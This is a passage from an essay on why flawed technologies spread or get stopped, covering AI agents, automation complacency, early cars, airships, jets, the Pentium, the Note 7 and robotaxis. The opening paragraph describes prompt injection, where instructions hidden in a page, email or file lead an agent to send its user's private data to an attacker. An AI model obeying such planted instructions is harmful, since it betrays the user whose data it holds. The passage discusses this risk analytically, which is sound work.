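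The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to such systems in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). His main worry is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The agent may follow them and, for example, send the attacker its user's private data. Rehberger argues that companies give agents increasing access even though nobody has a reliable defence, because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison agreed, and predicted in January 2026 that coding agents were due for a disaster like Challenger. He said he takes the risk too, because nothing bad had happened any time he ran an agent with few restrictions.

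In one respect the agents' record is even less reassuring than the shuttle's, because an attacker, unlike the cold, can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. A thousand safe sessions are good evidence that an agent rarely deletes files by accident, but very little evidence of what it would do if attacked. On the other hand, a user who runs an agent on a spare computer with no passwords or private data has little to lose from accidents or attacks, and can reasonably stop reading every command.

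### Why rarer failures can do more harm

Each time people use a product without a problem, they have a reason to trust it a little more and check it a little less. In an experiment that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues reported in 1993, people monitored an automatic system in a simulated cockpit. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

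If people check a product less as it fails less often, it becomes more dangerous only when the share of failures they miss grows faster than the failure rate falls. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, whose research on baggage screening Feigh cites, found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. But out of every 1,000 bags, they would have missed about 35 targets in the first case and 3 in the second.

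Software that fails less often can easily let more errors reach customers if people stop checking altogether. The bookkeeper whose software got 10% of invoices wrong caught nine in ten of the errors, so 1% of her invoices reached customers with a mistake. Suppose the software improves until it gets only 1.5% wrong. Reading every invoice now costs her more than it saves, so she stops, and customers receive 50% more wrong invoices than before. She has made the right decision for herself and has not normalized the errors. Her average gain per invoice has risen from $12.55 to $16.70.

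A good record also encourages people to use a product where failures are more severe. If the bookkeeper lets the same software pay her suppliers, a misplaced decimal point could cost her thousands of dollars instead of $200. She may also lose the ability to notice such an error. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that his or her coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all the code.

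Airports deal with the problem by making threats appear more often. Their scanners insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then show screeners whether they spotted the fakes. A company could likewise plant known errors in its AI system's output, and use them to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. But it would have to keep paying reviewers to read work that is nearly always correct, and that expense would become harder to justify as the system improved.

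## Why early automobiles spread despite high death rates

The failures described so far mostly wasted people's time or money. Early cars killed people, and daily newspapers covered the deaths heavily, yet for years manufacturers could not keep up with demand. People kept driving despite frequent crashes, although, as Carlsmith suggested, they might well give up flying if planes kept crashing. The early car is therefore hard to reconcile with the expectation that danger will keep a product off the market.

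### The American record

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives figures for every year since 1900. These are some of them:

| Year | Motor vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 312,000 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1916 | 3.6 million | 7,766 | 30.03 |
| 1929 | 26.7 million | 29,592 | 14.97 |
| 1966 | 93.9 million | 50,894 | 5.50 |
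| 1972 | 118.8 million | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate per mile peaked in 1909. Over the next twenty years it fell by two thirds, but annual deaths grew 25-fold because people drove so many more miles. The number of vehicles grew about 86-fold over the same period. Annual deaths did not peak until 1972.

The earliest death rates per mile are rough. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated miles driven until 1923, so the 1909 figure must be a later reconstruction. It implies that the average vehicle covered about 8,300 miles that year, compared with 7,400 in 1929, which is hard to believe for cars on dirt roads. If people drove less, the true death rate was even higher.

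The council's numbers also differ from the federal ones. The council puts the 1923 death rate at 18.65, compared with 21.02 in the federal table, and counts 46,980 deaths in 2021, compared with 43,230. Since 1976 the federal count has left out people who die more than 30 days after a crash, which explains part of the 2021 gap. Both series show the same long decline in the death rate.

An owner's car had a considerable chance of killing someone. There was one death a year for every 266 vehicles in 1909, and one for every 900 in 1929. *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007) reports that pedestrians made up about three in four city traffic deaths in the 1920s. If city cars in 1929 killed at the national rate, each had about a 1 in 1,200 chance a year of killing a pedestrian, and a 1 in 3,600 chance of killing anyone else, including its owner. A buyer who considered only the danger to people in the car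 therefore ignored most of the risk.

### Unreliable cars and eager buyers

Early cars also broke down a lot. Makers sold them for cash on delivery and without a warranty, so buyers had none of the protection that Akerlof thought a guarantee could give them. Demand still far exceeded supply, according to Flink's *The Car Culture*. One group of manufacturers raised its average price from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905, because wealthy customers would pay it.

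Early motorists had modest standards of reliability. Thirty-four cars set out in July 1905 on an 870-mile tour of New England, which Charles Glidden, a millionaire enthusiast, had organised to test them. Most of the drivers worked in the car industry and presumably knew how to fix a car. One participant concluded that the automobile was now "almost foolproof", even though seven cars did not finish.

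People cared about reliability up to a point. The manufacturer Alexander Winton sold cars almost entirely to engineers who wanted to experiment with them until 1899, when he drove from Cleveland to New York with a newspaper reporter. After the trip, he sold them to the general public. In 1901 an Oldsmobile took nine days to get from Detroit to New York, and the next year the company sold a record 750 cars in New York. But once people believed that a car would usually arrive, manufacturers had less reason to prove it. Only 13 cars entered the Glidden tour in 1909 because, as one official explained, the companies could already sell everything they made.

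A car that often breaks down can still be much better than a horse. Suppose a country doctor can visit 8 patients a day by horse and 12 by car, but only 4 on a day when the car breaks down. If that happens one day in ten, he averages 11.2 visits and should buy the car. He would do better with the horse only if the car broke down on more than half of days. Doctors were among the first people in most towns to own a car, and Flink says they consistently found cars cheaper and more reliable than horses.

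Early automobiles competed with horses, which were also unreliable. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) reports that city horses fell about once every hundred miles, and a badly injured one might die where it fell and block the street. In 1872 an epidemic among horses in the Northeast halted transport, and fire ravaged the centre of Boston because there were too few healthy horses to pull the fire engines.

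#### Why the most reliable cars lost

Buyers could have chosen more dependable cars than petrol ones. *The Road to the Model T* (Wells, 2007) compares the steam, electric and petrol cars on sale around 1900. Critics thought electric cars the cleanest, quietest, simplest and most reliable. Petrol cars were noisy, smelly, hard to start, easy to stall and often in need of repair. In 1900 American companies made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars, but by 1903 petrol cars led production.

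Electric cars were reliable for a narrower range of trips. They could go only about 25 miles between charges and did badly on hills and rough roads, whereas petrol cars could get through snow, mud and sand. Someone who wanted to visit a town 40 miles away had a chance of getting there in a petrol car but none in an electric one. Wells argues that the best type of car depended on what people wanted it to do, so petrol engines were not simply superior.

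The Rolls-Royce Silver Ghost was versatile and dependable. According to Brand's *Three Maintenance Philosophies Fought for Control of the Auto Industry*, one covered 14,000 miles in 40 days in 1907 and stopped only for punctures. But one American buyer paid $12,000 for a Silver Ghost in 1921, while the touring version of Ford's Model T cost $298 by 1923. Rolls-Royce built nearly 8,000 Silver Ghosts in about 20 years, and Ford built more than 15 million Model Ts.

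The Model T needed constant maintenance. Owners had to grease it at 24 points, and it had no oil filter or water pump, so the oil got dirty quickly and the radiator clogged. Drivers expected punctures and carried patches. Ford designed the car for people used to repairing their own machines, and gave it cheap standard parts that hardly changed in 19 years.

This made each failure less severe. A driver with a patch might lose half an hour to a puncture instead of the whole day. The savings on price were also large enough to make up for many such delays. The Model T is good evidence that people will accept frequent failures they can fix cheaply, but it doesn't explain why they accepted the deaths.

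### Were cars more dangerous than horses?

Horses killed a lot of people too. They bolted, kicked and trampled bystanders, and their carriages were hard to brake and tipped over easily. Morris reports that in Chicago in 1916, horses killed 16.9 people for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles. Motor vehicles killed about 21.5 people per 10,000 nationwide that year. On these figures, a car was only slightly more dangerous than the carriage it replaced.

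The comparison favors cars because it sets a crowded city against a country with many empty roads. Chicago had 65,651 automobiles in 1916, according to the Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*. The Lyttelton Times' *Deadly Motor-Car* (1916), a New Zealand newspaper report, cites police records showing that cars killed 205 people in Chicago between 1 January and 9 September. At that pace, they would have killed about 45 people per 10,000 cars in a year, well over twice the rate for horse-drawn vehicles. The figure is rough, partly because cars from outside Chicago also used its streets.

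But counting deaths per vehicle also exaggerates the danger of cars relative to wagons, since a car usually travelled much further. The newspaper article *Streets Safer Than the Chicago Homes* describes a coroner's commission that reviewed four years of reports from the city. For every five million miles travelled, horse-drawn vehicles had about 26 accidents and cars had about 12. The commission counted accidents rather than deaths, though, and car accidents were probably more often fatal because cars were faster.

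The best available comparison of deaths per mile comes from an interested party, the American car manufacturers' association. *More Accidents With Horses* (Bay of Plenty Beacon, 1949) reports the association's claim that American horses travelled about 13 billion miles in 1909, and that they and their vehicles killed 30 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have killed 3,900 people that year.

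A 1910 article, reprinted in Click Americana's *Automobiles were the safest way to travel back in 1910*, quotes census figures of 2,152 deaths from horses and 632 from cars in the previous year. The federal table lists 1,174 deaths from cars, so the census missed many. If it missed the same share of deaths from horses, the true number was about 4,000, similar to the estimate above. The two estimates may rest on the same records, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

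If the rate of 30 is about right, cars in 1909 killed roughly one and a half times as many people per mile as horses did, and the two rates became equal between about 1914 and 1918. Total deaths kept rising after that because people drove more. In 1929 Americans drove 198 billion miles, about 15 times as far as all the country's horses had travelled in 1909.

Accident deaths also don't include all the harm that horses did. In 1880 the horses of New York and Brooklyn produced three to four million pounds of manure a day. Flies bred in it and spread typhoid and infant diarrhoea. Nobody knows how many people this killed, but public health officials wanted horses out of the cities. Many people expected cars to make city life healthier.

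Most city people, however, were not choosing between a horse and a car. In 1908, according to another Chicago Public Library page, Chicago had only three vehicles of any kind for every 100 residents. Most people walked or took streetcars. For them, cars were mainly an extra danger, though the streets had never been safe. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, estimates that traffic killed about 21 in every 100,000 San Francisco residents in 1906. In 1927, when cars dominated the streets, traffic killed a record 158 people there, or about 26 per 100,000 if the population had reached 600,000.

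### Public anger and the fight over the streets

People who did not drive had little say in what buyers chose, and many of them were furious. In *Fighting Traffic*, Norton (2008) argues that city people saw the car as an intruder. Streets had belonged to everyone, including children at play, and when a driver hit someone, most people blamed the driver. A 1923 cartoon, which Norton describes in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, shows a motorist kneeling before a car's grille and offering it a bowl of dead children. The Chicago Tribune kept a running count of deaths from cars, guns and moonshine. According to Chicago magazine, 687 people died on the city's roads in 1924.

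The courts mostly sided with pedestrians. According to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, a New York traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege, which the state could limit or withdraw. A safety expert complained the same year that juries nearly always made the car's owner pay, whoever was responsible. Drivers therefore paid for some of the harm they did to others, though money hardly compensates parents for the death of a child.

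Some people wanted cars to have governors, devices that stop an engine from exceeding a set speed. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not. Those in favour suggested limits that averaged about 35 miles per hour. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law that would have required every car to have a governor set at 25 miles per hour.

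The city's voters rejected the proposal in November 1923 by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Norton attributes this to a massive and well-funded campaign by the car industry and its allies. Cincinnati Magazine reports that opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, while one manufacturer paid the entire $1,392.66 cost of the campaign in favour. The opponents told voters that the law would isolate the city and ruin its businesses.

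Money alone probably doesn't explain such a lopsided result. The opponents spent about seven cents per vote cast, and they included the city's doctors and its main labour organisation as well as the Chamber of Commerce. Norton himself says most city families still had no car at the end of the decade, so many who voted against governors must have been pedestrians. But they were voting on one awkward plan, which would have applied to visitors' cars and would not have stopped drivers from coasting downhill at full speed. The vote doesn't show that people were content with the death toll, which was 103 in Cincinnati that year and 201 in 1934.

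#### Inventing the jaywalker

The industry won the vote but was frightened by it. Norton argues that car makers, dealers and motoring clubs learned from it that they had to change people's minds about what streets were for. They could use an existing insult, "jaywalker", which meant someone too foolish to know how to walk in a city and came from "jay", a country bumpkin. In safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a parade in New York a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

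In Los Angeles, a group dominated by car interests hired a researcher to write a traffic code. The code took effect in January 1925 and confined pedestrians to crosswalks on downtown streets. At first the police blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that onlookers would laugh at them. The code became a model for cities across the country.

The industry also tried to change how newspapers covered accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, sent newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, analysed the responses and sent its conclusions back to the papers. Before any forms came back, George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Five leading newspapers used the word "jaywalker" or a variant of it 124 times in 1924, more than in all the years up to 1922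 combined.

Early critics of the automobile counted total deaths, while the industry preferred rates, according to research by the sociologist Itai Vardi cited in Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015). In 1924 a national safety conference adopted the industry's measure, deaths per vehicle. By that measure, the roads became more than three times as safe between 1909 and 1929, although 25 times as many people were dying on them. A rate per mile is the right figure for somebody deciding whether to make a trip, but it is much less useful to a pedestrian, whose danger depends on how many cars go past.

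### Did people simply want cars?

Norton concludes that the car's takeover of American cities was neither the democratic choice of a majority nor "the product of a free market". In *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (2020), the legal scholar Gregory Shill similarly blames industrialists and their allies in government for abandoning mass transit for the private car. Other historians believe Americans got what they wanted. Scott Bottles, whom Norton quotes, wrote of Los Angeles that "the public decided" to make room for cars.

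Flink's evidence supports Bottles on the early years. By 1907 people commonly called the car a necessity, and bankers worried that too many families were mortgaging their homes to buy one. Farmers hated the speeding tourists who frightened their animals, but they bought cars in large numbers once cheap, sturdy models appeared. Even the Long Island Protective Society, one of the fiercest opponents of speeding, said it had nothing against cars and that many of its members owned them.

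Buyers wanted the speed and freedom that cars gave them. The timing also counts against any theory that the industry talked them into buying. In 1923, when the national campaign against jaywalkers had barely begun, Americans already had 15.1 million motor vehicles, more than half as many as in 1929.

But the campaign helps explain why cities let cars go so fast. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour, and a car held to that speed had little advantage over a horse. Motorists also had influence well before 1923. Flink says that early state laws usually reflected the views of the automobile clubs, and speed limits became more lenient after 1906, as more people bought cars.

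Norton and Bottles are partly answering different questions. Demand for mobility explains why people bought cars, but it took politics to decide who had to give up the streets to them. Cities also had options between banning cars and giving them the streets, such as limiting their speed. A car that could not exceed 25 or 35 miles per hour would still have been far faster than a horse, and would probably have killed fewer people. The sales figures show that buyers found cars worth the risk, but not whether pedestrians would have accepted it.

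### How driving became safer

Americans adopted the car first and made it safe over the following decades, much as a software company sells a program and fixes it later. Most of the important measures came when tens of millions of people were already driving:

| Measure | Year | Motor vehicles in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve states require all drivers to have a licence | 1909 | 0.3 million |
| The last state, South Dakota, requires licences | 1954 | 58.5 million |
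| Congress funds the interstate highways | 1956 | 65.1 million |
| Congress passes the first general law on vehicle safety | 1966 | 93.9 million |
| New cars must have seat belts | 1968 | 100.9 million |
| The first state, New York, passes a law requiring people to wear them | 1984 | 166.2 million |

Early licences did little to keep bad drivers off the road. In 1909, applicants in most of the states that required a licence could get one by post by giving little more than their name, address, age and type of car. Motorists themselves had been asking for driving tests since about 1905, but state governments were reluctant. European countries regulated cars and drivers much earlier. Flink thinks that the European approach was clearly safer, but that the American one gave people cheaper cars. Many of those cars did not meet even the very low safety standards of the time.

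Yet the death rate per mile fell by 88% between 1909 and 1966, before any general federal law set safety standards for building cars. Roads gained smoother surfaces, traffic signals and eventually motorways that separated opposing traffic. Drivers gained experience, and pedestrians learned to keep out of the way, so part of the improvement came from pedestrians giving up free use of the street. Manufacturers also made some changes voluntarily. For example, the car that replaced the Model T in 1927 had brakes on all four wheels and a safety-glass windscreen. These changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

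The death rate then rose from 4.92 per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and annual deaths went up by 40%. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous, especially the Chevrolet Corvair. ABC 17 News notes that he also blamed the government for weak standards that left drivers safe only if they never made a mistake. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and the scandal helped get a law through Congress.

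The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set mandatory safety standards for all new cars. The first took effect in 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is now responsible for the standards, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths by 2019, or about 16,500 a year.

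That number comes from an agency assessing its own work, and Vardi is wary of such claims because they depend on a forecast of how many people would otherwise have died. The long-term trend is also inconclusive. The death rate fell by about 3.6% a year between 1909 and 1966 and by only 2.6% a year between 1966 and 2024, but it may well be harder to make a fairly safe car safer. The best evidence for the law is that the death rate had been rising and began to fall the year after it passed. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, an article by the CDC, the federal public health agency, counts the century's decline in road deaths per mile as a public health success, which implies that the market did not achieve it alone.

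New standards work slowly because they don't change the cars people already own. Americans were also driving more each year, so annual deaths kept rising until 1972 even though deaths per mile were falling. The rate has continued to fall recently, to 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

Cars were most dangerous per mile when there were hardly any of them, so the United States never had to decide whether to accept the number of deaths that the same rate would cause today. At the 1909 death rate per mile, the driving Americans did in 2024 would have resulted in about 1.5 million deaths, though people would surely have driven less or demanded stricter laws.

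## Technologies that failures stopped or slowed

The car, Unix and Windows all succeeded despite serious faults, but people study them because they succeeded, so readers can't infer from them how often flawed products succeed. Statisticians call this problem survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that got through some filter. Suppose 200 flawed products go on sale and 190 fail because of their faults. A history of the ten survivors might read exactly like one written in a world where only ten had failed, and readers would need a count of the failures to tell the two cases apart.

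Failures are hard to count, especially when a company abandons a product during testing. Medicine is a partial exception, because companies must test drugs on people before selling them. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter those trials are never approved, many because they don't work well enough. A list of harmful drugs that reached pharmacies, such as thalidomide, would omit all of these failures.

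People also undercount the products that failures stopped, because they remember the Hindenburg and forget the products that customers quietly stopped buying. The six famous cases below can therefore show how failures stop a product, but not how often.

### Three aircraft

Passenger airships used hydrogen, which burns easily, because the United States produced nearly all the world's helium and restricted exports. Germany's commercial airships had carried passengers since 1910 without a passenger death. But in October 1930 the British airship R101 crashed and burned in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, and Britain abandoned airships.

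The Germans kept flying hydrogen airships for almost seven more years. On 6 May 1937 the Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey in front of newsreel cameras, and 36 people died. Investigators thought that a spark had probably lit leaking hydrogen, but nobody has proved what caused the leak or the spark. Germany never carried paying passengers on hydrogen again. The Zeppelin company had planned to use helium in its next airship, but the United States refused to sell it any, and by the summer of 1939 flying boats were taking passengers across the Atlantic. Helium wouldn't have removed every danger. The American naval airship Akron used it, and 73 people died when it crashed in a storm in 1933.

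The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. A year later one broke up near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed a storm. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed them on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

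Engineers put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, because metal fatigue had started a crack at the corner of a window. The aircraft lost near Elba and Naples had made only 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had tested for fatigue before release, but it had first put its test section under unusually high pressure, which unintentionally made the metal more resistant to cracking. A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, three weeks before Boeing's larger 707, but most airlines bought the 707.

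Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

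On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. (Carlsmith's report misdates the crashes.) China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The MAX had crashed about once in every 250,000 flights, a failure rate that would be very good for almost any product other than an aircraft. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software, and airlines have since bought it in large numbers.

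In all three cases, people kept flying after a disaster that looks in hindsight like sufficient warning, but they had reasons at the time. R101 was a different design from the German airships, there was a storm at Calcutta, and the FAA had told pilots what to do if MCAS went wrong. The first catastrophe of its kind often has a plausible explanation that leaves the product usable, and in these cases it took a second one to rule that explanation out.

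### A chip and a phone

In 1994 Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly because a table inside it lacked five entries. Intel found the fault that summer, planned to correct it in later chips, and kept selling the faulty ones. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, independently found the fault and told colleagues in October.

Intel said that a typical spreadsheet user would get an error from the Pentium once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but was also promoting a rival chip, said once in 24 days, and stopped shipping the computers on 12 December. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000 because Intel assumed roughly 1,000 divisions a day and IBM about 4.2 million, and IBM also thought each division in a real spreadsheet was about 90 times more likely to go wrong. On 20 December Intel offered a replacement chip to anyone who asked and set aside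 $475 million to cover the cost. Few private owners seem to have accepted the offer.

Samsung put its Galaxy Note 7 phone on sale on 19 August 2016. Two weeks later it announced a recall, when it knew of 35 overheated batteries among 2.5 million phones. It gave customers replacement phones with batteries from another supplier, but those batteries had a different defect. One replacement started smoking on an aircraft in Louisville while passengers were boarding. Samsung stopped making the phone in October. By then American regulators had 96 reports of overheating from about 1.9 million phones, or about one in 20,000.

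In December, 7% of the American phones, about 130,000, had still not been returned, so Samsung sent out an update that stopped them from charging. Some were probably sitting unused, but other owners knew that the phone might catch fire and preferred to keep it. Samsung survived easily, and its next flagship phone sold well.

### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

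California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company hadn't told it about the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business.

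Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles without anyone at the wheel. Human drivers would have roughly one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, by the benchmarks Waymo uses, so this crash alone doesn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The DMV acted because of what the car did after the impact and because it no longer trusted what Cruise told it.

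Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a much longer record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average drivers would have had (about 3 instead of 58). It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

A company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but independent researchers also found a large advantage for Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often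 than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles.

The size of the advantage depends on the method. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists the institute's results by city. The reduction was smallest in San Francisco, at 35%, compared with 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. Both results could be right, because injury crashes are a different category from crashes serious enough to report, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

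Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate for 2024, human drivers would have killed about three people over the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

#### Recalls and a growing fleet

Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a human driver would find strange. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall after several cars had driven past closed ramps into roadworks. In November the DMV, the same agency that had stopped Cruise, barred Waymo from California's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said three cars had entered restricted construction zones on separate occasions and a fourth had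 tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The agency called them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet, though another report put it at 3,871. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, and that it was still working on a remedy. The June recall evidently hadn't dealt with every way the cars could drive into roadworks.

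The safety figures don't cover this fault, because Waymo compares its cars only with people driving on surface streets, not freeways. Good results on those streets don't show that the cars can interpret a line of traffic cones on a freeway.

These recalls have not deterred Waymo's customers or lenders. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, three months after the first recall and more than in any earlier month. In October, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and had just borrowed $5 billion. It planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

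Waymo's record fits Carlsmith's expectation that self-driving cars would be quite safe by the time they were common. But nobody could have collected enough driverless miles to prove this before deploying the cars. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To be 95% confident of doing better, a company would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. To show the same for deaths, at the national rate, it would have to drive about 250 million miles without one. Simulations and tests with a safety driver can provide some evidence earlier, but part of the proof that such a product is safe enough is available only after deployment.

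### What the stopped products had in common

The table compares the six products with early cars, the CrowdStrike update and Waymo.

| Product | Severity | Visibility of the failure | Could people name one cause? | Was there a substitute? | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen airships | 36 deaths in the last disaster | Caught on film | Hydrogen, though not what lit it | Ocean liners, and soon flying boats | The German operator and government |
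| Comet | 56 deaths in the two crashes of 1954 | Obvious, but the cause took months to find | Yes, metal fatigue | Propeller airliners | The airline, then the British government |
| Pentium | Wrong answers, no known injuries | Hidden until a mathematician noticed | Yes, missing table entries | Older chips, then corrected ones | Intel, under pressure from IBM and the public |
| Galaxy Note 7 | Burns and fires | Obvious | Yes, one for each type of battery | Many other phones | Samsung, working with regulators |
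| 737 MAX | 346 deaths | Obvious | Yes, MCAS | Older 737s and Airbus models | Regulators |
| Cruise | One serious injury | Obvious on video, but missing from a report to regulators | Yes, the attempt to pull over | Ordinary taxis and Waymo | California's DMV, then General Motors |
| Early cars | Thousands of deaths a year | Obvious | No | Horses and streetcars | Nobody |
| CrowdStrike | Billions of dollars in losses | Obvious | Yes, one faulty update | Rival security programs | Nobody |
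| Waymo | Few serious injuries | Obvious | Yes, for closed lanes | Human drivers | California's DMV, on freeways only |

Some of the stopped products did far less harm than the tolerated ones. The flawed Pentium injured nobody, while American cars in 1929 killed as many people every four or five days as both 737 MAX crashes together. The number of people killed at once may matter more than the total. A plane crash that kills 157 people leads to an international investigation, whereas local authorities investigate 157 separate road deaths one by one.

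Visibility and the availability of substitutes don't distinguish the two groups either, since CrowdStrike's failure was highly visible and its customers could have bought a rival program. Whether people could identify a specific cause distinguishes them better. People could blame each of the stopped products for something fairly specific, while drivers, pedestrians, road builders and manufacturers could all blame one another for car crashes. But CrowdStrike is again an exception, because people knew which update had caused the outage.

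CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update quickly, so customers who kept the program no longer faced that danger, whereas people who kept flying on Comets or charging Note 7s did. Perhaps a product is most likely to be stopped when people can identify the fault and the maker can't remove it quickly. California's treatment of Waymo fits this fairly well, since the company had no finished remedy for closed lanes and lost the use of freeways, though its taxis continued to run elsewhere.

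That rule deserves little confidence. It comes from nine hand-picked cases, and speed of repair was added to the comparison only after the other features failed to explain CrowdStrike. With so few cases and so many features to choose from, some combination will nearly always fit.

All six products reached the public before anyone stopped them. This is weak evidence about how well testing works in general, because products stopped earlier wouldn't be on the list, but de Havilland, Samsung and Boeing all tested extensively and still missed or misjudged the fault. Regulators made the decisive move against the Comet, the 737 MAX and Cruise. Intel and Samsung withdrew the Pentium and the Note 7 themselves, and the airship's operator and government gave it up together. IBM, a very large customer, pushed Intel to act, but there is little sign in any case that ordinary buyers had already abandoned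 the product, and they often had no time to. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only three days after the Ethiopian crash, so nobody knows whether passengers would have boycotted it.

The Comet, the Pentium and the 737 MAX came back in corrected form, and Samsung sold refurbished Note 7s with smaller batteries in South Korea in 2017. Hydrogen airships and Cruise's taxis never returned. Of these failures, only the airship's ended the technology itself. Jet airliners, large phones and driverless taxis all continued after the failed products, sometimes supplied by a competitor.

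### Does danger slow AI down?

A list of disasters misses products that spread slowly because people are careful. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such caution already holds AI back wherever its errors are dangerous. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and deciding to use those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but a company has to learn from real use how to make a reliable product. Where mistakes have serious consequences, it can't safely learn very fast.

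"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts the slow testing of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, where losing harmed no one. They call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and expect it to hold back AI agents too, even in jobs such as booking travel. They also describe limits imposed by regulation, citing American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI, and mention credible worries that such rules are already too burdensome.

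Waymo's fleet is good evidence for this view. Google began the project in 2009, and seventeen years later Waymo has about one vehicle for every 66,000 motor vehicles in the United States, even though the best available data suggest that its cars are safer than the average driver. Hospitals' experience with Epic's sepsis tool also gives buyers a reason to go slowly.

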